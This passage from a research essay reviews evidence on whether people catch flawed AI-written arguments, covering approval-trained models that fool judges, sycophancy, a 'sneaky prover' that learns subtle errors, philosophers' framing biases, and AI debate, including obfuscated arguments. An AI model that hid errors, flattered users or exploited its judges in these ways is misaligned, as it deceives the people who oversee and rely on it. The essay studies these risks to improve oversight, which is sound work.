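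After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic. The judges therefore relied more on running tests, which the trained model was good at passing. One faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same task passed 58% of the full set, but its judge could easily find the error because the code was clear. Text that is hard to follow can evidently hide mistakes, as fluent arguments can.

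The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the training built in the judges' weakness. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. They had noticed that people mostly wrote simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They defend this reward on the grounds that it agreed with human judges almost as well as the judges agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). The question-answering results don't have this problem, though three minutes is very little time to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words.

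A comparison with a different reward suggests that training for approval was to blame. Wen and colleagues also trained the models only on whether their answers were correct, and had people judge 160 of the results. The models became more accurate, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the increase in wrong answers that judges accepted was much smaller than after training for approval. The question-answering model gave unconvincing explanations, which often left judges unsure. Being unsure is better than being confident in a wrong answer, but it also means that explanations of right answers didn't help people much.

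### Newer evidence on training

Later work is consistent with this result but doesn't repeat the central test, which checked people's judgments of answers from before and after training against an answer key. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that, after RLHF, the share of a model's answers with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test on product descriptions, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading but technically true statements. The ratings show that the evaluators were satisfied, but they don't establish that anyone believed something false.

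In the 2025 political study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested training directly for persuasion. They trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 possible replies. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The differences between two versions of GPT-4o were larger. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between them, so the role of human approval in that difference is unknown.

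Training for approval can also teach a model to agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users so much that it had become unreliable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how ratings that favour agreement can make the trained model agree uncritically.

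Belief bias is a problem for training as well as for reading. If raters accept bad arguments for conclusions they like, a model trained on their ratings will learn to produce such arguments. Each user will then see more arguments that suit their own views, which are the ones readers are least inclined to question.

### Training for answers that people can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers avoids the problem of convincing mistakes, but it can make the model's solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these highly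 optimised solutions as checking less optimised ones.

To keep the solutions readable, the researchers trained the model, called the prover, against a much smaller one, called the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns a reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates the same way. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the wrong ones it rated as correct, and the cycle repeats. If the process works perfectly, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong one, however well disguised.

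Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people who had 45 seconds to check each one. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly, although the training had used the small verifier and no human judges. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before this training, and more of them were correct.

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only on right answers, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a legibility tax. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the loss in the original study at about 20 percentage points (60% accuracy instead of 80%). They avoided it by using two models, one that solves the problem and one that rewrites the solution to be easier to check without changing the answer. Accuracy on test problems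 was 57.0% for the solver, 56.9% for the rewritten solutions and 22.3% for their version of the original method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

A rewritten solution may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. This doesn't matter much to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the answer was found. It matters more when the solver is wrong, because the rewriting model then has to justify a wrong answer, and its training rewards it for being convincing. Kim and Lee's method relies on the verifier to catch these cases.

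The same training could also make mistakes harder to spot, as the sneaky prover shows. Over successive rounds, its wrong solutions went from having several obvious mistakes to having a single subtle one, such as turning one sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. People also became worse at spotting its mistakes, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human test may have been flawed. Anyone with such a model could use it to write errors that people miss.

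Both methods also need problems with known answers, since the verifier learns from solutions already marked right or wrong. Developers have plenty of such problems in mathematics and programming. An argument about abortion or free will has no answer key, so someone has to judge it instead, and the model can learn to exploit whatever that judge overlooks.

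## Does expertise or philosophical training protect readers?

Experts could be harder to fool because they know the relevant facts, reason better, or are less influenced by irrelevant details such as wording. An expert may have one of these advantages without the others. A historian of the Reformation would reject Claude's claim that early monastery records called the reformer "Luther Martin". A logician who knew no history could only confirm that the claim, if true, would support the conclusion. The logician should do better with the argument that internships "exploit" people in the sense of making use of them, because the flaw is that "exploit" changes meaning.

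Knowing the facts is the protection with the best evidence behind it. In the quiz experiments, people resisted wrong answers mostly because they already knew the right ones, and Yeo and colleagues found that people who knew little about a topic were especially easy to mislead. But experts have this protection only within their own field. A cardiologist knows no more about tax law than anyone else, and people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

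Moral and philosophical questions often depend on very few facts, so training in philosophy would have to help readers in ways other than supplying facts. Researchers have mostly tested whether it makes people less sensitive to irrelevant details.

### The same dilemma in a different order

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair was the trolley dilemmas about pulling a switch and pushing a man. The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected everyone else's.

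Perhaps the philosophers had answered too quickly or knew too little about these particular dilemmas. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested these possibilities in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged the switch dilemma and one other, in which someone either pushes the man or uses a lever to drop him through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

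People who saw the switch dilemma first gave it an average of 3.2, on the good side of the neutral 4. People who saw it second gave it 4.2, on the bad side. Judgments of the other dilemmas moved much less, so the order also changed how many people rated both actions the same:

| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, switch and push | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, switch and trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
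| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The specialists in ethics shifted by 30 points and the other philosophers by 10. There is no sign that specialists are better, but the difference was not quite statistically significant, so we can't conclude that they are worse.

Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. The safe programme saves 200 of them, while the risky one has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under the safe programme. Among philosophers, 32% of those who read about lives saved chose the risky programme, compared with 79% of those who read about deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

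Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order and wording of the cases affected their answers just as much. Order and wording also had just as much effect on philosophers who already knew the dilemmas, claimed expertise on them or reported having a stable opinion.

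Some of these shifts may be more reasonable than they look. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than the one described as 600 deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario people read, and it did not. In the trolley dilemmas, people who have just condemned pushing the man may judge flipping the switch more harshly to be consistent. But if the dilemmas had come in the other order, they would have made their answers consistent with a different verdict.

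The effects of order on philosophers' general principles are less certain. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that, after the dilemmas in the earlier experiment, 62% of philosophers who had seen the switch first supported this doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push first. When the order of a second pair of dilemmas worked in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. The 2015 experiment found no such effect, with 59% support in one order and 62% in the other. The order of examples seems to change philosophers' verdicts on those examples, but it may not usually change their general principles.

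### The expertise defence

Philosophers often test a theory by asking whether its implications for an imaginary case seem intuitively right. Experimental philosophers have challenged this practice by showing that such intuitions depend on irrelevant factors, though at first they mostly studied people without philosophical training. The usual reply, the expertise defence, is that trained philosophers' intuitions are more reliable, so studies of the public don't count against them. Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that defenders often compare philosophy with mathematics and physics, where the public's mistakes are no reason to doubt the experts.

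Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the expertise defence needs philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning less likely to be swayed by irrelevant factors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results weaken the claim of being better, but philosophers' intuitions could still be different. In the disaster scenarios, for example, philosophers chose the risky programme less often than other academics under both descriptions, but changing the description shifted their choices at least as much.

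Other experiments are slightly more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, and the question mentioned either the five people saved or the fisherman killed. The wording had a significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers. Whether a disaster was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost affected both groups.

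The framing effects were somewhat smaller among the philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. An effect that is significant in one group but not in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ, since the two results might fall just on either side of the cut-off. In the discussion below their article, Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the result for the shark scenario would not survive a correction for having tested five effects, though they still expect it to replicate. They argue that even if it does, defenders of philosophical intuition should not find it very reassuring, because nobody could have predicted by reflection alone which effects philosophers would resist.

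Tobia and colleagues had reported that both groups judged dilemmas differently depending on whether they were about the reader or someone else, though in opposite directions. Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment found no such effect in either group. But *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports that people became more favourable to pushing the man when the dilemma included extra options that should have made no difference, and Horvath and Wiegmann list this among the effects that influence moral philosophers. Outside ethics, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, measured how much people knew about the free will debate and found that expert knowledge did not remove the influence of extraversion on their judgments.

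Experts in other fields learn partly from their mistakes, as when a chess player misjudges a position and loses the game. Philosophers get no comparable correction when they misjudge a trolley problem. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers do get enough feedback on their intuitions. However, colleagues can't correct a bias they share, and evidence that the order and wording of cases affect philosophers' judgments suggests that they often share such biases.

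### An unstable intuition is not a missed fallacy

None of these experiments asked philosophers to evaluate an argument. Participants judged cases, and someone whose verdict on a case is unstable may still be excellent at noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow. The two abilities meet when an argument uses a verdict on a case as a premise, as this invented example does:

- It is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. Diverting the trolley is morally equivalent to pushing the man. Therefore, it is wrong to divert the trolley.

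A philosopher should easily see that the argument is valid, but whether it seems sound depends on the second premise. In the 2015 experiment, 45% of people who saw the footbridge push first rated the two actions the same, compared with 24% of those who saw the switch first. A writer who wants readers to accept this argument would therefore do better to start with the push. A language model can easily write both versions, and a reader with a doctorate in ethics may be as susceptible to the push-first version as anyone else.

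Philosophical training seems to help readers suppress some inferences that don't fit the context, such as inferring from "I see your point" that the point is in front of the speaker's eyes. Research described in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* found that professional philosophers were better at this than psychology undergraduates, which ought to help them catch equivocations. But the philosophers were no less prone to a related bias, in which a word's most prominent sense influences how people understand a sentence even when the context calls for another sense.

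### Does studying philosophy improve reasoning?

People with philosophical training do well on tests of reasoning. One popular test uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if 5 machines make 5 toys in 5 minutes, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 toys? (The answer is 5 minutes.) *One Way To Do Philosophy* describes a study of about 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training scored up to three times as high on such tests as those without. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite 1991 research by Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups, including schoolteachers.

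Those comparisons can't show that studying philosophy made anyone a better reasoner, because people who reason well may be more likely to study it. In Danry and colleagues' study, doing well on the trick problems did not reliably protect participants from deceptive AI explanations.

Direct tests of teaching have had mixed results. In a study by Cheng and colleagues (1986), a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many people choose A and 4, but the correct choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. People who choose the 4 are looking for a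 case that fits the rule instead of one that would refute it. Readers make much the same mistake when they check that a conclusion is compatible with the premises but don't ask whether it could be false even if the premises are true.

A longer education in philosophy may do more. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez analysed data from more than 600,000 American college students. Students who went on to major in philosophy were already ahead when they arrived, so the researchers adjusted for first-year differences. Philosophy majors still finished ahead of students in other subjects on tests of verbal and logical reasoning and on self-reported intellectual habits. This is much better evidence that training helps than a simple comparison of philosophers with everyone else, but it doesn't completely rule out selection, since the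 students who choose philosophy might have improved faster in any subject.

Courses in argument mapping teach a narrower skill. Students diagram a text's conclusion, the reasons for it and the objections, which forces them to decide what each sentence is supposed to support. Simon Cullen, Judith Fan and colleagues reported in 2018 that students in a Princeton seminar on the technique improved more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. These questions often ask what is wrong with a short argument, so the result is relevant to finding flaws. But the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, and students answering a test question know that there is something to find. People reading a chatbot's answer seldom get that hint, and few will stop to diagram it.

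### Philosophers reading AI-written philosophy

Experiments on AI-written philosophy have mostly tested whether readers can identify the author of a text or how they rate its quality. In a 2023 study, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, put the same questions to Dennett and the model, and asked readers to pick out his answers. *From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in research, reports that the experts did better than chance but less well than expected. GPT-3 was already old in 2023, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

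Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran detection software on a sample of 11,954 papers published since 2021, which flagged about 12% of the text from 2026 as AI-written. Expert referees presumably read most of those papers before publication and either did not recognise the AI's writing or did not object to it. They may have accepted many of the papers because the arguments were good.

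A three-year study by Meng, Liu and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars, who rated anonymised answers to philosophical questions and gave interviews about AI. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports that the scholars came to recognise AI's competence but still denied that it was really doing philosophy, citing its lack of understanding, embodiment and responsibility. In their blind ratings, however, they credited its answers with the kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. The researchers describe this as a failure to update expectations, but someone can consistently find an answer original without believing that its source understands the question.

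The first AI Philosophy Competition will provide a larger set of expert verdicts. Its organisers, Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, want to measure AI's philosophical abilities in a way that other philosophers can inspect (Weinberg, 2026, *A Request from an AI*). Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit up to three mostly AI-written essays, with a report on how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) describes the competition and a September 2026 study as attempts to test how well AI can produce philosophical research.

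How well AI writes philosophy is a different question from how well philosophers catch its mistakes. If an essay wins a competition despite a subtle error that none of the judges notices, the result counts as a success for the AI, and the judges' failure goes unrecorded. Philosophers also value arguments for reasons other than soundness. They have admired Anselm's ontological argument for the existence of God for centuries, although most of them think it fails, while a sound argument may be too obvious to be worth printing. Judges can mark an essay down for its style, too. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, complains that AI-written papers are painful to read and tend to dwell on minor technical points, which are good reasons to reject a paper but not errors in its reasoning.

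Recognising that an AI wrote something can still be useful. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) argues that a human expert's authorship is evidence that a view deserves attention, even if an AI could have produced the same text. Suppose that 60% of essays by human philosophers and 40% of essays by AI are sound, and that a reader gets equal numbers of each. A reader who accepts every human essay and rejects every AI one would have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, for a d′ of 0.51, without following any of the arguments. Given only AI essays, the same reader would reject them all and have a d′ of 0.

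In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), an expert rated the logic of counterarguments lower than students or AI models did. The expert may have noticed flaws that the others missed, or may have been a stricter grader.

### Experts checking flawed work

A proper test would give experts sound and unsound AI-written arguments in their own field and count how many of each they accepted. No one seems to have published such a test with philosophers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) comes close, but its judges are language models. It finds that the models people generally consider better are also better at judging philosophical arguments.

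The closest evidence about people comes from programming. Wen and colleagues had 10 students judge programs written by a model. The students had relevant skills, though they were not professional engineers, and they still accepted more faulty programs after the model was trained to gain approval.

Even experts may struggle to read the mathematics they are supposed to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who called the work "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She also thought that mathematicians had a lot to learn from it, so she was criticizing the writing rather than the soundness of the results. But an expert who needs an AI to explain a proof is also judging the explanation, which may leave out or obscure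 the step that fails.

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having a computer check a proof written in a formal language. Strohmaier hopes for something similar in the more formal parts of philosophy, such as decision theory, where AI could translate published theories into logic and search for counterexamples, though he knows of no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem. A computer could confirm that the trolley argument above is valid, but a person would still have to decide whether diverting a trolley is equivalent to pushing a man in front of it. Philosophers' answers depend on which case they read first.

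## Does hearing the opposing argument help?

A reader who misses that "exploit" changes meaning halfway through the argument about internships may see it at once when someone points it out. Debate between two AIs relies on this, because each AI has a reason to point out the other's mistakes to the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such debates as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

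### The case for debate

Suppose one AI recommends a holiday in Alaska and another recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first AI objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge hadn't considered. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a point that the judge can settle, and the judge doesn't have to think of the objections alone.

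Debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose an AI claims there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. Its opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. At least one of those answers must be wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong count and asks the same question about it. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

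Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an AI should be more likely to win by arguing for the truth. But an opponent can also raise bad objections to good arguments, so the judge must be able to tell good objections from bad ones.

Suppose a hypothetical reader accepts 90% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones when nobody objects, which gives a d′ of 0.76. An opponent then objects to every argument and finds the real flaw whenever there is one. If correct objections convince the reader 80% of the time and mistaken ones 20%, the reader accepts 72% of sound arguments and 14% of unsound ones, and d′ rises to 1.66. If both kinds of objection convince the reader 80% of the time, the reader accepts 18% of sound arguments and 14% of unsound ones. The reader is then much harder to persuade but worse at telling sound arguments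 from unsound ones than with no objections, with a d′ of 0.16.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears a single AI that argues for the wrong answer about half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person who questions one model about its answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. The comparison understates how reliable chatbots are, because they are right more than half the time on most questions and aren't usually told to defend a wrong answer.

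### Early experiments with short stories

The first human experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because people wrote the arguments or the models were much weaker than today's. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. Each argument came with short quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any other material the researchers gave them.

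On the roughly half of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The quotations helped but the arguments did not, perhaps because neither writer had replied to the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counterarguments and gave 16 better-qualified judges up to five minutes. These judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counterarguments and 74.8% without them, which was not a significant difference.

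Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with similar questions. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from a university debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. This time the judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could, and they could show the judge short passages that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

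When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, and judges were right more often in those cases (87%) than when it defended right ones (74%).

Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes, about 25 each in human debate and human consultancy. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, a problem that an opposing debater is supposed to solve. But in 38% of the debate mistakes, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

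*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found that debate between AIs helped people judge more accurately. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo, chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument, and again hid the story from the judges but let the debaters quote it. People were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive models made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This is encouraging because models have since become much more persuasive. However, Khan and colleagues warn that their debaters had been trained to be honest and that a deceptive model might behave differently.

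These two studies found a benefit, but Parrish and colleagues had not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three explanations that Michael and colleagues gave for the difference: their debates were longer, their judges couldn't see the story, and their judges could ask questions. The questions were probably not the reason, because Khan's judges did equally well whether or not they could ask any. Hiding the story probably mattered a great deal, because the judges then depended on the debaters for everything they knew about it.

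### Judges with opinions of their own

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, which people are more likely to have strong feelings about than the plot of an obscure science fiction story. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who judged claims before and after three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o. The table shows how often they were right.

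| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points overall after debate and fell by 1.3 points after consultancy. (The improvements of 15.2% and 4.7% for the two groups in their abstract compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy.) Debate helped both groups about equally. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy did them so much harm. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

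### Rebuttal or comparison?

A debate gives the judge an advantage even if the debaters never answer each other, because the judge can compare two cases instead of assessing one alone. Under the bell-curve model behind d′, a judge with no response bias who is equally good at assessing each case should do better in debate by this amount:

z(debate accuracy) = √2 × z(consultancy accuracy)

The √2 comes from the judge having two separate clues to the answer instead of one. The table compares this prediction with the actual results.

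| Study | Consultancy | Predicted from comparison alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 82% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80% | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% | 64% | 70% |

Comparison alone could account for nearly all of the gain in Khan's study and in Michael's study with human debaters. The prediction for Rahman's study is too low because those judges did have a response bias. They ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 63% of the time when the consultant was wrong. Allowing for that bias raises the prediction to 68%, close to the actual 70%.

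This calculation is rough because debaters often had fewer words each than consultants, and because the COVID-19 judges relied partly on what they already knew, which a second argument wouldn't double. Still, it suggests that these experiments are better evidence for hearing both sides than for rebuttal, and the case for debate rests mainly on rebuttal. Parrish's counterarguments didn't help either. To separate the effect of rebuttal from that of hearing both sides, researchers would have to compare debates with pairs of arguments written independently.

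### Reading both sides before trusting a model

People who use a chatbot usually expect it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this expectation in an experiment with 192 people, who answered hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an OpenAI model from 2023, and they knew it was right most of the time. The model's first answer, which the researchers call its guess, was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

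People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's guess. Their average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in the guess to 74%, compared with 83% for everyone else. They were also more accurate when the guess was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis.

Overall, people who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant in the planned test. A person who always copied the model's guess would have been right 75% of the time. Reading both arguments also didn't significantly widen the gap between how far people moved towards right guesses and how far they moved towards wrong ones. It may simply have made people less willing to defer to the model. That helps when a model is often wrong, but it lowers accuracy when the model is usually right and the reader can't tell when it is wrong.

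### Evidence that the judge can trust

In the story experiments, a debater could misinterpret a passage but couldn't invent one. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Otherwise the dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to choose between two consistent accounts. If Claude cites an early monastery record that calls the reformer "Luther Martin" and its opponent replies that no such record exists, a judge who can't look it up learns only that they disagree.

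Debate can help without a hidden text. Rahman's debaters had reference sources but no story to quote. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported that debates about little-known science and technology raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% for single judges and from 45.8% to 65.3% for panels with weighted voting. But all of these questions already had established answers.

### Flaws that nobody can find

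In the example about counting primes, the opponent always knew which half of the range contained an error. Sometimes an opponent can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose the question is whether a number with several thousand digits is prime, and it is in fact the product of two large primes. A standard test can show quickly that the number isn't prime, but not what divides it. A dishonest AI picks some large number X and argues as follows:

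- Nothing from 2 up to X divides the number.
- Nothing between X and the number's square root divides it either.
- Therefore, the number is prime.

The argument is valid, and exactly one premise is false. To identify that premise, the opponent would have to find where the smaller factor lies, which could take more computing power than either AI has. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses an example of this kind to explain the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which both debaters know that an argument has a flaw but neither can locate it. People debating physics problems have also constructed such arguments, so the difficulty isn't confined to number theory.

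The honest debater can say only that one of the steps must be wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about any long, sound argument. Spot checks don't help much. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, a judge who checks five at random will find nothing wrong 95% of the time. A judge who was 50% confident that the argument was sound should therefore be only 51% confident after finding nothing wrong.

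*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. It identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way one of its key claims could fail, and prover–estimator debate as a possible remedy. In this version of debate, the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be wrong instead of having to name the false one. If an argument had 100 equally suspicious steps, the opponent could give each a 1% chance of being false. If those chances were independent, the argument would have only a 37% chance of being free of errors. This remedy is theoretical, and someone still has to decide whether the estimates are reasonable.

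An opponent who finds a flaw may still need a long time to explain it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a dishonest debater could exploit this by making one plausible but misleading point after another, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

### Debating philosophy

Debaters can quote few passages that would settle a philosophical question. They can show what Kant wrote, or what share of philosophers accept a view, but no document settles whether we can wrong the dead. They often appeal to intuitions about cases instead, and philosophers judged the trolley dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them.

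Philosophy also has many arguments whose flaws are hard to locate. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains aren't a heap. Nearly everyone agrees that this argument has a flaw, but philosophers still disagree about where it is. Some moral arguments have the same form: a newborn baby has a right to life, one day's development never makes the difference between having that right and lacking it, and so a fertilised egg has it too. Even people who accept the conclusion for other reasons can see that this argument is suspicious.

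An opponent can sometimes show that an argument is unsound without saying which premise is false. Here the opponent only has to show that the same reasoning would prove that a million grains aren't a heap, just as the basketball example was used to show the flaw in the argument about the pope. But this works only when the same flaw appears in a case that everyone agrees about. If the flaw is in a single premise about consciousness or personal identity, there may be no such case, and the debate may end with one AI denying a premise that the judge finds plausible.

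In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues conceded that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because people may not give up mistaken moral views they already hold. Michael and colleagues also warn that political and ethical questions might produce different results from the questions they studied.

The closest test on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion had no human judges. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 such questions, with another AI as the judge. The questions had no agreed answers, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whichever spoke second, although speaking order has nothing to do with who is right. The debaters also won more often when they defended the position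 they had given before the debate, yet a different AI that compared pairs of arguments rated the ones *against* those positions as better. The AI evaluations were therefore inconsistent about which arguments were good.

Tamura and colleagues found that about a third of participants changed sides on a trolley dilemma after hearing ChatGPT's argument against their answer, but nobody can say whether their new answers were better.

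Planting flaws in arguments would allow a proper test without an answer key. Judges could read either the original argument that unpaid internships are wrong or a version that equivocates on "exploit", with or without an AI opponent's reply. If debate works as Irving and colleagues hoped, the reply should reduce acceptance of the equivocating version much more than acceptance of the original. If it reduces both equally, it has made judges harder to persuade without helping them tell the two versions apart.

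## Do more time, money or discussion with others help?

Readers might judge arguments better if they took longer, had more to gain from being right, or discussed them with others. Time and money should help readers who miss a flaw because they aren't trying hard enough. Discussion should help those who can't find the flaw themselves but would recognise it if someone pointed it out.

### Hurried and unhurried judgments

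Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked 1,012 people whether headlines from social media described real events accurately. Each person saw 16 headlines, half of them true. About 600 participants judged each headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of dots. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. The other participants judged each headline once, with no time limit.

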